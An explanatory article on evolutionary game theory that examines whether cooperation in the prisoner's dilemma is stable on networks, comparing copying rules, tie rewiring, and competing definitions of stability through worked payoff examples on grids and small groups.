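# Is cooperation stable once cooperators have clustered on a network?

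## The prisoner's dilemma on a network whose ties can change

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread or die out in a population whose members interact, earn payoffs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Biologists developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to explain animal behaviour, and social scientists and physicists have since applied it to human societies. One of its central problems is to explain why people and animals cooperate so much, even though a helper gives something up and those who take help without giving any do better.

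Since the early 1990s, much of the work on this problem has placed the population on a network, where each member deals with only some of the others. In many of these computer models, cooperators form clusters and cooperation seems to last, especially when members can drop partners who exploit them. How far to trust that result depends on the game, the network, the rule for copying and the rule for changing partners used in the models.

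### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns R, the reward. If both defect, each earns P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Whatever the partner does, a player earns more by defecting, because T > R and P > S, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators do.

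Many modellers use a simpler form, which *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* sets out: a cooperator pays a cost c so that the partner receives a larger benefit b, while a defector pays nothing and accepts whatever comes. That gives T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 1 (R) | −1 (S) |
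| A defector earns | 2 (T) | 0 (P) |

Suppose that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else (a "well-mixed" population) and that each member plays ten partners. If 90% of the population cooperates, a cooperator meets on average nine cooperators and one defector and earns 9 − 1 = 8, while a defector facing the same ten partners earns 18. If only 10% cooperate, a cooperator earns −8 and a defector earns 2. Defectors earn ten points more whatever share of the population cooperates, because they avoid the one-point cost of cooperating with each of their ten partners.

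The replicator equation, the standard equation for such a population, predicts how this gap changes the share of cooperators. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, write it as dx/dt = x(1 − x)(U_C − U_D), where x is the share of cooperators and U_C and U_D are the average earnings of cooperators and defectors. Here U_C − U_D is always −10, so cooperation shrinks towards zero from any starting share below 100%. A population made up entirely of cooperators stays that way only because there is no defector to copy.

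*Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009) treats the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt as the standard set. In the snowdrift game the payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P, so a player facing a defector does better to cooperate than to defect. Cooperators and defectors therefore coexist stably even in a well-mixed population. In the stag hunt the order is R > T > P > S, so a player does best by matching the other player's choice. This makes it a coordination game, in which the danger is that players defect out of fear that others will.

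### The network

In these models each node of the network is an agent, and agents play only with their neighbours, the agents they share a tie with. An agent's degree is its number of ties. On a square grid every agent has the same degree, usually four or eight. In a "scale-free" network most agents have few ties and a small number are hubs, with far more ties than average. Average degree varies widely among real networks. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) cites averages of 4 for co-authorship among mathematicians, 15 among biologists and 30 among film actors.

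The clustering coefficient measures how often an agent's neighbours are neighbours of each other. An agent with four neighbours has six possible pairs among them, and if three of those pairs share a tie, its coefficient is one half. A cluster of cooperators, by contrast, is a patch of the network where cooperators mostly adjoin other cooperators. Such patches can form even when the clustering coefficient is zero, as it is on a square grid where each agent has four neighbours.

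### Copying

Strategies spread by imitation. In most models, an agent adds up what it earned from all its neighbours, then looks at one or more of them and decides whether to switch strategies. Three rules for that decision are common.

Under "copy the best", an agent adopts the strategy of the highest earner among its neighbours and itself. The rule is deterministic unless the highest scores are equal, in which case the agent picks between them at random.

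The Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics, compares an agent A with a single randomly chosen neighbour B. A takes over B's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β × (payoff of B − payoff of A)])

β sets how strongly payoffs affect the decision. At β = 0 the decision is a coin toss, and at very large β agent A always copies a better earner and never a worse one. At intermediate values, agents sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less, which can represent error or poor information.

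Local replicator dynamics also compares A with one random neighbour, B, but A never copies a lower earner. If B earned more, A copies B's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, by Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, describes a version that divides this difference by the larger of the two players' degrees and by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game.

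The rules can differ considerably in how strongly they favour higher earners. With the payoffs in the table, a defector earns 30 points more than a neighbouring cooperator if each has 30 ties and the same mixture of neighbours. Under copy the best, the cooperator switches for certain if none of its neighbours earns more than that defector. Under local replicator dynamics, it switches with probability one third. Under the Fermi rule with β = 0.005, the value Santos and colleagues used in their main simulations, the cooperator switches with probability 0.54 and the defector would copy the cooperator with probability 0.46, so selection is weak.

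According to *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), such differences generally do not change the outcome in a well-mixed population. They can change it on networks. Tomassini and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma on fixed scale-free networks and found that the amount of cooperation varied with the copying rule. Under the "copy the best" rule, it also varied with whether agents updated all at once or one at a time. Subtracting 1 from every payoff leaves the dilemma unchanged, but it could sharply reduce cooperation when agents had different numbers of ties and their payoffs were summed over those ties. The percentage of cooperators found in one model is therefore hard to apply to another.

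### Cooperators on a fixed grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that the prediction for well-mixed populations can fail when interaction is local. They placed players on a square grid, where each played its immediate neighbours. In most of their work these were the eight surrounding squares, and in some versions each player also played itself. All players then simultaneously copied the strategy of the highest scorer among themselves and their neighbours. The payoffs were R = 1 and P = S = 0, and only the temptation T varied. This slightly weakens the dilemma, because a cooperator earns the same against a defector as another defector would.

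Szabó and Fáth recount that cooperators survived indefinitely over a range of temptations, from random starts with roughly equal numbers of each strategy. The cooperators had no memory and could not punish anyone, but they survived in compact groups, where they earned mostly from one another. *Evolutionary game theory* gives cooperators a final share of zero in a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, at every temptation it covers.

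Nowak and May found that cooperators and defectors coexisted on the grid under certain conditions. Letting players also play against themselves widened the range in which cooperators survived. Outside a narrow band of temptation values, the final share of cooperators also depended on the starting share. When cooperators were scarce at the start, repeated runs ended with very different shares of them, because compact groups of cooperators seldom formed by chance. EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, a tutorial to a 2004 article in *Nature*, explains that in the snowdrift game, local interaction tends to reduce cooperation instead.

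The 1992 model is still the usual starting point. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) traces later research, including work on scale-free networks and networks that change over time, back to it. One reason to move beyond the grid is that it protects cooperators less as each agent's number of ties grows. When Santos and colleagues gave each of 1,000 agents 30 fixed ties, the results matched those for a well-mixed population. Another reason, according to *Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition* (2025), is that static networks cannot capture the shifting interactions of real societies.

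### Changing partners

Rewiring means cutting a tie to one partner and forming a tie to another. The total number of ties usually stays the same, so an agent cannot form ties to everyone.

Under the rule that Santos and colleagues use, an agent is satisfied with a tie if the partner cooperates and dissatisfied if the partner defects.

- Between two cooperators, nothing happens.
- Between a cooperator and a defector, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to stay. The Fermi formula, applied to their total payoffs, gives the chance that the cooperator gets its way. If it does, it moves the tie to a randomly chosen neighbour of the defector.
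- Between two defectors, both want to leave. The same formula decides which of them keeps the tie and takes it to a new partner.

A defector's neighbour is a reasonable choice of new partner. Defectors also look for cooperators, so their neighbours are more likely than most agents to be cooperators, and an agent with only local information can find them.

Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, give each agent a level of trust in each neighbour that rises and falls with the payoffs from that neighbour. Agents with low average trust are more likely to cut a tie. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, let ties break at random, with a probability that depends only on the two agents' strategies, and replace each broken tie with one to a random stranger.

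Modellers can easily build the answer into a rule for how ties change. If cooperators may link only with cooperators and defectors only with defectors, for example, cooperation will do well. Perc and Szolnoki warn against this and argue that modellers should treat defectors as no less skilful than cooperators at finding good partners. The rule of Santos and colleagues largely meets this standard, since both types want the same partners and compete for them by the same formula.

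The speed at which ties change matters as well as the way they change. Santos and colleagues measure it with a time-scale ratio, W, which is the typical time for a change of strategy divided by the typical time for a change of ties. Each step of their simulation is a strategy update with probability 1/(1 + W) and a rewiring attempt otherwise. At W = 0 the network is fixed, at W = 1 the two kinds of event are equally common, and at W = 4 four steps in five are rewiring attempts. With 30 ties per agent and the payoffs in the table, cooperators died out at low W and eliminated the defectors once W passed about 4.

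### Emergence and persistence

Results like that one can address either emergence, which is whether a few cooperators can spread through a population of defectors, or persistence, which is whether cooperation that is already common lasts when a few defectors appear. Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2010), in *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations*, distinguish the two and point out that much of the literature addresses only persistence. This is because many simulations, including those of Santos and colleagues and of Pestelacci and colleagues, begin with half the population cooperating. Perc and Szolnoki describe starting with equal odds for the two strategies as the most common set-up in the field.

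Whether cooperation survives can depend on how many cooperators there are at the start. In the model of Wu and colleagues, when ties change much faster than strategies and ties between cooperators last long enough, cooperators take over if their starting share is above a critical value and disappear if it is below. A population can therefore sustain cooperation that is already common, even if a few cooperators could not have established it under the same rules.

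Studies of emergence also use a much lower standard for success. In a well-mixed population of N agents, a lone agent's strategy that had no effect on its earnings would still take over by luck with probability 1/N. Researchers say that selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator's strategy takes over with a higher probability than that, which is 1% in the populations of 100 that Kun and colleagues simulated. Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found that on fixed networks, under one common updating scheme and with payoffs that matter only slightly, this requires b/c to exceed the average degree. With 30 ties per agent, the benefit of helping would have to be more than 30 times its cost. Santos and colleagues got complete cooperation at a ratio of 2, but they let agents change their ties and started with half the agents cooperating.

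Starting with half the agents cooperating is not a clean test of whether cooperation persists. Modellers usually scatter the cooperators at random, so at first many of them have defectors for neighbours and no cluster to protect them. In 40 runs on fixed scale-free networks with the copy-the-best rule and a high temptation to defect, Tomassini and colleagues saw cooperation fall at the beginning every time. It often recovered, but in about a fifth of the runs it never did. Those failures happened before cooperation had established itself. To test established cooperation, they let the population settle before switching a few agents to the other strategy.

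## What it can mean for cooperation to be stable

Besides switching a few agents in a settled population to the other strategy, researchers consider disturbances in which a single agent looks for a higher payoff, errors keep occurring, or partners cut ties. Each disturbance has its own definition of stability, so a cooperative population can be stable by one definition but not by another.

A group of five cooperators, each tied to the other four, makes the definitions easy to compare. With b = 3 and c = 1, each member gains 3 and loses 1 on every tie, so it earns 4 × 2 = 8. If one member switches to defection, it earns 4 × 3 = 12. Each of the others then earns 6 from its three cooperating partners and loses 1 on its tie to the defector, for a total of 5.

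### One agent switches

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can earn more by changing its own strategy while everyone else's stays the same. The equilibrium is strict if any such change would leave the agent with less. The five cooperators are not in equilibrium, because any one of them could earn 12 instead of 8 by defecting. Five defectors are in a strict equilibrium, because each earns 0 and would earn −4 by switching to cooperation.

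In a prisoner's dilemma that agents play once on an unchanging network, a cluster of cooperators is never a Nash equilibrium, because a cooperator who switches to defection still saves the cost c on every tie. Researchers who call such a cluster stable mean something other than a Nash equilibrium, usually that defection does not spread by imitation.

### A few invaders in a large population

Biologists needed a definition that did not rely on animals reasoning about payoffs. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, in 1973, and Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, set out its formal conditions. Write E(X, Y) for the payoff to an X player who meets a Y player. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative strategy J, one of these holds:

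- E(I, I) > E(J, I)
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

The disturbance is a small number of J players in a very large, well-mixed population of I players. The invaders meet almost only I players, so whether they spread usually depends on what they earn from those meetings. If they earn exactly as much from them as the residents do, it depends on the invaders' rare meetings with each other.

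With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn 2 from each other and a defector earns 3 from a cooperator, so cooperation is not an ESS. Defection is an ESS, since defectors earn 0 from each other and a cooperator earns −1 from a defector.

The case of equal payoffs matters because invaders need not be defectors. Suppose everyone cooperates but would retaliate against a defector. An agent that cooperates unconditionally earns the same as everyone else, whomever it meets. The retaliators therefore have no payoff advantage over it and are not evolutionarily stable, even though no one has defected.

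An ESS also resists only small invasions. Maynard Smith noted that a game can have more than one ESS, in which case the population's starting composition determines which one it reaches.

The ESS conditions compare payoffs without describing how the population moves. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) described this movement with what is now called the replicator equation. It called an equilibrium stable if every path that starts near it leads back to it, a property now usually called asymptotic stability. The disturbance here is one small change in the strategies' shares, after which the population has time to recover. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) points out that a strict Nash equilibrium is always stable in this sense. Full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not stable in this sense.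 With c = 1 and one partner per agent, the replicator equation takes a population from 99% cooperators to 50% in 4.6 units of time, and to 1% in 9.2.

Taylor and Jonker showed that the two definitions agree when there are only two strategies but can differ when there are more. In one of their examples, three strategies coexist in a mixture that is asymptotically stable but not evolutionarily stable. A small group using two of the three strategies earns more on average than the residents do, which violates the ESS condition. But one of the group's strategies earns much more than the other, so the group's composition shifts as it grows, and the population spirals back to the original mixture. The group could exploit its advantage only if its members shared their earnings.

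Some authors, including Ranjbar-Sahraei, Bou Ammar and colleagues in *Evolution of Cooperation in Arbitrary Complex Networks* (2014), use "stable" in a weaker sense, in which a disturbed population has to stay near the equilibrium but need not return to it. In their model, agents choose a level of cooperation between 0 and 1 and move towards their neighbours' levels, more strongly towards neighbours who earn more. If everyone is at the same level, no one moves, so every uniform level is an equilibrium. If everyone is at 1 and one agent drops to 0.9, then on a network where all agents have equally many ties, their levels converge to a common value between 0.9 and 1. The population stays close to full cooperation but does not return to it, and a long series of such drops could lower cooperation substantially.

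### Small populations

In a group of five, one defector is already 20% of the population, and luck can carry almost any strategy to a takeover. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, adapted the ESS to this situation. At each step of their process, one agent reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen agent. Fitness is 1 − w + w × (average payoff per partner), where w is the strength of selection. In a population of N agents, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a single mutant meets two conditions:

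- The mutant has lower fitness than the residents.
- The mutant's strategy takes over the population with a probability ρ below 1/N, the figure for luck alone.

The probability of a takeover is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ)

where fᵢ and gᵢ are the fitness of a mutant and of a resident when there are i mutants. The product runs from i = 1 to k, and the sum from k = 1 to N − 1.

If one of the five cooperators becomes a defector, its average payoff per partner is 3, against 1.25 for each of the others, so cooperation fails the first condition. With w = 0.1, the formula gives ρ = 0.27, which is above 1/5, so cooperation fails the second condition too. A lone cooperator among four defectors has lower fitness than they do and takes over with probability 0.13, which is below 1/5, so defection is evolutionarily stable. But a population that a single mutant has a 13% chance of taking over is far from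 stable in the everyday sense.

Whether a strategy is stable can depend on the size of the population. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues give an example of two strategies that are both evolutionarily stable in an infinite population. In populations of up to 12, only one is stable. Both are stable in populations of 13 to 52, and only the other is stable in populations of 53 or more.

They also derived a rule for coordination games, which matters here because fast rewiring can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In such a game, invaders do worse than the residents until their share of the population passes some threshold. If selection is weak and the population is large, the residents are stable only if that threshold is above one third. If it is lower, selection opposes the first few invaders but still makes them more likely to take over than they would be by chance. *On inferring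 evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* proves that such cases exist for every finite population size.

### Invaders on a network

In *Evolutionary stability on graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008) worked out how the ESS condition changes when agents interact only with neighbours. They assumed a very large population, weak selection, fixed ties and the same number of neighbours, k, for every agent. A few invaders start at random positions. Because copies of an invader appear next to it, the invaders soon form small clusters, which on average resemble a line. The invader at the tip has one fellow invader and k − 1 residents as neighbours. The resident strategy is evolutionarily stable if the line tends to shrink.

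Whether a cluster of cooperators shrinks depends on who competes when a place becomes free. Under "death-birth" updating, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the place in proportion to their fitness. For example, defectors might be invading a network where each agent has k = 4 neighbours and a cooperator loses c = 1 to give a neighbour b = 3.

- If the cooperator next to the tip dies, its three cooperating neighbours, who earn 8 each, compete with the defector at the tip, who earns 9.
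- If the defector at the tip dies, the contest that matters is between a neighbouring cooperator, who earns 5, and the next defector in the line, who earns 6.

Ohtsuki and Nowak add up the payoffs on each side, counting each competitor once for every opponent it faces. The cooperators' total is 3 × 8 + 5 = 29 and the defectors' is 3 × 9 + 6 = 33, so the line of defectors grows. If b rises to 5, the cooperators' total is 59 and the defectors' is 55, so the line shrinks.

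In general, cooperation is the only ESS under this rule when b/c > k. If an agent can also keep its own strategy, with probability proportional to its fitness, the requirement rises to b/c > k + 2. Under "birth-death" updating, an agent reproduces in proportion to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Cooperation is then never an ESS, because a cooperator at the boundary competes directly with the defector exploiting it.

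In other games, the network can also make a stable strategy unstable. In one of Ohtsuki and Nowak's examples, residents earn 2 from each other and an invader earns only 1 from a resident, so the residents are in a strict Nash equilibrium. But residents earn nothing from an invader, while invaders earn 3 from each other. On a network with three neighbours each, the invaders spread, partly because they lower the payoffs of the residents they compete with. Ohtsuki and Nowak conclude that passing the ordinary ESS test is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability on a network.

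Their conditions do not cover the group of five, although each member has four neighbours. With b = 5, a defector there would earn 20 and its partners 11 each, so defection would still spread. The derivation treats an agent's neighbours as unconnected to each other, but in the group everyone is connected. Ohtsuki and Nowak met the same problem in simulations with 10,000 agents, 100 of them invaders. Their predictions were accurate on random networks but poor on a grid where each agent has six neighbours, many of them connected to each other. The simulations lasted only five generations, so they tested whether invaders begin to spread, not whether the residents survive in the long run.

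*Deterministic theory of evolutionary games on temporal networks* derives similar conditions for networks whose ties change over time.

### No disturbance, and errors without end

An absorbing state is one that a population can never leave under the model's rules. Any population with a single strategy is in an absorbing state under imitation without mutation, because there is no other strategy to copy. The five cooperators would meet this definition even if a helper lost a hundred times what the recipient gained, and five defectors would meet it too. The definition involves no disturbance, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if a defector arrived.

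The other extreme is a disturbance that never stops. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Foster and Young (1990) argued that the ESS does not capture long-run stability when chance keeps acting on a population, because several errors close together can push the population out of a state it would have returned to after any one of them. They therefore introduced stochastic stability. In the usual formulation, a state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends there does not approach zero as errors become ever rarer.

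One can often find such states by counting the mistakes needed to leave each state. Suppose the five agents copy only partners who earn more, but each occasionally switches strategy by mistake, with a small probability ε. One mistake is enough to end full cooperation, because the new defector earns 12 and the others copy it. Ending full defection takes mistakes by all five at once, because a single remaining defector would earn more than the four cooperators, and they would copy it. The probabilities of leaving full cooperation and full defection are therefore of the order of ε and ε⁵. As ε shrinks, the group spends nearly all its time in full defection, so only that state is stochastically stable.

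The result depends on how agents copy. In the process of Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues with w = 0.1, one mutant of either type can take over by chance. If mutations are very rare, the group spends about a third of its time in full cooperation and two thirds in full defection, so both states are stochastically stable. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites a proof by Bergin and Lipman that suitable error rates can select any state that is stable without errors. It also cites Glenn Ellison's observation that the wait for a switch can be extremely long. A state that is not stochastically stable could therefore outlast any experiment.

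### Agents cut ties

The definitions so far concern strategies. In 1996, the economists Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky proposed pairwise stability, which concerns ties and treats strategies as fixed. A network is pairwise stable if no agent would gain by cutting one of its ties, and no two unconnected agents could add a tie that benefits one of them without harming the other.

The network of five cooperators is pairwise stable because cutting a tie would lower a member's earnings from 8 to 6 and there are no ties left to add. Once one member defects, each of the others can raise its earnings from 5 to 6 by cutting its tie to the defector. If all four do so, the defector earns 0. The resulting network is also pairwise stable, because reconnecting to the defector would lower a cooperator's earnings by 1. Any network made up only of defectors is pairwise stable too, because a tie between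 two defectors earns neither of them anything.

The outcome after a defection therefore depends on whether the defector's partners cut their ties before one of them copies it. The defector earns 12 with four partners, 9 with three, 6 with two and 3 with one, while a cooperator still tied to it earns 5. If agents copy only partners who earn more, defection can spread until three of the four partners have cut their ties. The defector then earns less than its last partner, so the partner has no reason to copy it, but it has a reason to copy the partner. If one cooperator copies the defector before anyone cuts a tie, the two defectors earn 9 each and the three remaining cooperators earn 2 each.

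### Agents who look ahead

Agents that copy others do not foresee losing their partners, but an agent that does foresee it may turn down the 12 points from defecting. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ, and that the others permanently cut off anyone who defects, after one round. A defector then gets 12 points once, while a cooperator gets 8 points per round, or 8/(1 − δ) on average over the whole game. Cooperating earns more points if δ is above one third, so cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

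This calculation assumes that a defector finds no new partners. *Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks* (Immorlica, Lucier and Rogers, 2011) drops that assumption. In its model, a defector loses its partners after every round but can immediately propose ties to strangers, who know nothing about its past. Every agent can propose the same fixed number of ties and can also accept others' proposals. Cooperators keep the cooperating partners they find, so they gradually build up more ties than a defector ever has. The prospect of this larger network makes cooperation worthwhile.

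Agents in the model die at random, and newcomers replace them. Each newcomer sees what share of the population cooperates and chooses the strategy with the higher expected lifetime payoff. With payoffs in the same proportions as in the group of five, the formulas of Immorlica and colleagues give these results:

- If agents survive each round with a probability above 0.82, full cooperation is a stable equilibrium.
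- Between 0.80 and 0.82, the stable outcome with cooperation is a mixture in which most agents cooperate.
- Below 0.80, only universal defection is an equilibrium.

Universal defection is stable at every survival rate. At a rate of 0.9, newcomers choose to cooperate only if more than about 18% of the population already cooperates. The model of Wu and colleagues has a similar critical share.

"Stable" here means that the share of cooperators returns to its old level after a small change. To calculate this, Immorlica and colleagues assume that newcomers treat the changed share as permanent. They also prove that agents who are free to choose any strategy can sustain the same level of cooperation, under certain conditions on the payoffs. But the equilibrium they construct for that proof is much more fragile, because an agent that sees any share of cooperators other than the expected one defects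 from then on. A single agent can't trigger this, since one agent does not affect the share in an infinite population. If a small fraction of agents defected together, cooperation would end, whereas under the earlier assumptions the population would recover.

### Where authors talk past each other

The table applies the criteria to the example's payoffs, b = 3 and c = 1. For the ordinary ESS and asymptotic stability, it uses a very large, well-mixed population instead of a group of five.

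| Criterion | Disturbance | All cooperate | All defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | One agent switches to earn more | Fails | Passes |
| ESS | A few invaders | Fails | Passes |
| ESS in a finite population | One invader, with luck playing a part | Fails | Passes |
| Asymptotic stability | One small change in the shares | Fails | Passes |
| Absorbing state (imitation only) | None | Passes | Passes |
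| Stochastic stability (agents copy only higher earners) | Rare errors that never stop | Fails | Passes |
| Pairwise stability | One agent cuts a tie, or two add one | Passes | Passes |

Some apparent disagreements come from using different rows of this table. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes defection as the only ESS of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and also describes clusters of cooperators on a grid as resisting invasion by defectors. The first statement is about well-mixed populations, and the second is about Nowak and May's grid, where cooperators and defectors coexisted. By the ESS definition, defectors that establish themselves and persist have invaded, even though the clusters survive.

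Theorists also differ on whether an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) remains stable when agents interact on a network. According to Ranjbar-Sahraei and colleagues, Michael Kearns and Siddharth Suri found that it does if either the network or the placement of the invaders is random. Ohtsuki and Nowak found that it does not always remain stable. Both findings can be right, because Ohtsuki and Nowak's result is for agents with few neighbours, and their conditions approach the ordinary ESS condition as the number of neighbours grows.

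Simulation studies also use working definitions of stability, such as the pseudo-equilibrium, in which no strategy has changed for a set number of steps, and the quasi-equilibrium, in which a mixture of strategies lasts a long time before one takes over. When Santos and colleagues found that cooperators eliminated the defectors, the population had reached an absorbing state, because agents in that model change strategy only by copying and there were no defectors left to copy. In those runs, they did not test whether the final network could withstand a new defector.

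## How a cluster of cooperators holds off defectors at its edge

Defectors can threaten a cluster of cooperators from outside, by exploiting the members at its edge, or from inside, if a member switches to defection. A cluster can resist one threat without resisting the other. The payoffs on a square grid with fixed ties show why.

### A flat edge on a fixed grid

Suppose each agent plays its four nearest neighbours, and a straight line separates a large block of cooperators from a large block of defectors. A cooperator at the line has three cooperating partners and one defecting partner, so it earns 3(b − c) − c, or 3b − 4c. The defector across the line has one cooperating partner and earns b. The cooperator earns more whenever b exceeds 2c. With b = 3 and c = 1, it earns 5 and the defector earns 3, so defectors at the line tend to copy cooperators and the block grows.

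A lone defector in the middle of the block does much better. All four of its partners cooperate, so it earns 4b, while each of those partners earns 3b − 4c. With the same values, that is 12 against 5. Even a cooperator whose partners all cooperate earns only 4b − 4c. However large b is, the defector earns more than any of these cooperators, so defection spreads at first.

How far defection spreads does depend on b. Under the copy-the-best rule, with all agents updating at once, the lone defector's four partners all switch. The original defector then earns nothing, and each new defector has three cooperating partners and earns 3b. With b = 5, that is 15, which is less than the 16 that cooperators deeper in the block earn. The cooperators next to the new defectors copy these higher earners and keep cooperating, so the invasion stops for good at five defectors. With b = 3, the new defectors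 earn 9 and the cooperators deeper in the block earn 8, so defection keeps spreading inside the block, even though the block would be gaining ground at its outer edge.

Many models do not test whether a cluster of cooperators can withstand defectors that appear inside it. Hauert and Szabó point out in *Game theory and physics* (2005) that agents that change strategy only by copying a neighbour can change only where the two strategies meet, so a defector cannot appear in the middle of a solid block unless the model includes mutation. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010) adds mutation to a game in which groups of neighbours contribute to a common pool, and notes that a cooperative cluster can erode quickly once defectors get inside.

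### Why edges do not stay flat

Cooperators on a grid need a much larger benefit than the condition b > 2c implies. In *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, Hauert and Szabó (2025) simulated this game with four neighbours per agent and the Fermi rule. At the noise level they used for their main results, cooperators died out unless the benefit was at least about 47 times the cost.

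An EvoLudo tutorial shows much of how cooperators hold off defectors, using a broad, straight strip of cooperators with defectors on both sides. Defectors cannot get through the straight boundary, but cooperators can expand across it. However, the cooperators advance unevenly, which makes the boundary ragged and lets defectors invade. Small clusters of cooperators break away and move among the defectors. Growing clusters often split in two, and shrinking ones are likely to disappear.

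A ragged boundary is weaker because of the payoffs. Suppose one defector at a flat edge copies the cooperator opposite it, leaving a single cooperator sticking out past the edge.

| Agent | Cooperating partners | Earns | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator deep inside the block | 4 | 4b − 4c | 8 |
| Cooperator at a flat edge | 3 | 3b − 4c | 5 |
| Defector opposite a flat edge | 1 | b | 3 |
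| Cooperator that sticks out alone | 1 | b − 4c | −1 |
| Defector beside that cooperator | 2 | 2b | 6 |
| Lone defector inside the block | 4 | 4b | 12 |

The cluster's advance has given the defector beside the protruding cooperator a second cooperating partner, so that defector now earns 6, more than the edge cooperators. If b exceeds 4c, the edge cooperators still earn more than this defector, but the protruding cooperator earns less than the defector at any b.

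Cooperators' survival also depends on noise, which under the Fermi rule makes agents sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less. Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators could withstand the highest cost of cooperation at an intermediate level of noise, and that this limit fell towards zero as noise became very low or very high. At the main noise level, defectors also survived whenever cooperation had any cost. In large populations, clusters of cooperators could persist for a very long time, but they did not clear the grid of defectors.

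The shape of a cluster affects how exposed it is to defectors. Nine cooperators in a three-by-three square have 12 ties to defectors, whereas nine in a single row have 20. Langer, Nowak and Hauert (2008), in *Spatial Invasion of Cooperation*, studied the shapes that form when a few cooperators spread through a population of defectors. In successful invasions, cooperators and defectors quickly reached a local balance, and the mixture then expanded evenly across the grid. Under favourable conditions, the cooperators typically formed one ever-growing cluster with specks of defectors scattered through it. The cluster persisted despite these defectors because cooperators regained ground about as fast as they lost it. Under harsher conditions, the cooperators formed separate, compact clusters, which minimised exploitation.

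### Benefits, costs and the number of neighbours

A more general condition for cooperation on fixed networks is that b/c must exceed k, the average number of neighbours. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that this rule applies to the persistence of cooperation as well as its emergence. When it holds, a lone defector in a population of N is less likely to take over from the cooperators than 1/N, the probability expected from chance alone.

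The rule comes from a contest between a cooperator and a defector for an empty place next to both. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Clusters form as strategies spread, and when payoffs have little influence, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. It gains b from that extra neighbour but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its advantage is b − ck, which is positive when b/c > k.

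The derivation assumes that ties never change, that payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces, and that the population is much larger than k. It also assumes death-birth updating, in which neighbours compete for a dead agent's place. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the condition in simulations of 100 and 500 agents, with an average of 2 to 10 neighbours each. It was necessary but not quite sufficient, though it came closer to being sufficient with 500 agents. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* reports that the threshold can fall below the average number of neighbours if agents with more neighbours update their strategies less often.

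On the four-neighbour grid, the rule requires b to exceed 4c, whereas the threshold is 2c at a flat edge and was about 47c in the noisy simulations. These thresholds are compatible because they measure different things under different conditions. The flat-edge threshold comes from comparing two payoffs at one moment. The rule compares the chance of a takeover with what luck alone would produce, under weak selection, and with death-birth updating it also includes the payoffs of agents one step back from the boundary. In the simulations, selection was stronger, and each cooperator at the edge competed directly with the defector exploiting it. When the rule is met in a population of 100, one defector has less than a 1% chance of taking over, but new defectors may keep arriving, so the protection for an established cluster is limited.

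For many real networks, even the condition b/c > k is very hard to meet. Santos and colleagues cite networks that average between 2 and 170 ties per member, so the benefit of helping would often have to be more than ten times its cost. They concluded that fixed ties cannot explain cooperation in well-connected groups, so they let agents change partners.

### Replacing a defecting partner

Suppose the cooperator at the flat edge can cut its tie to the defector and form one to another cooperator. It then has four cooperating partners and earns 4b − 4c, while the defector has none and earns nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator's earnings rise from 5 to 8 and the defector's fall from 3 to 0. The cooperator now earns more than the defector whenever b exceeds c, which is true in every prisoner's dilemma of this kind. The new partner also gains, since it has one more cooperating partner.

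If the new partner is also a defector, the cooperator still earns 5, so the value of rewiring depends on how likely a new partner is to cooperate.

Rewiring can also help against a lone defector inside the cluster, but only if the defector's partners leave it before they copy it. The defector earns 3 points less for each partner that leaves, but any partner that copies it becomes another defector with cooperating partners of its own.

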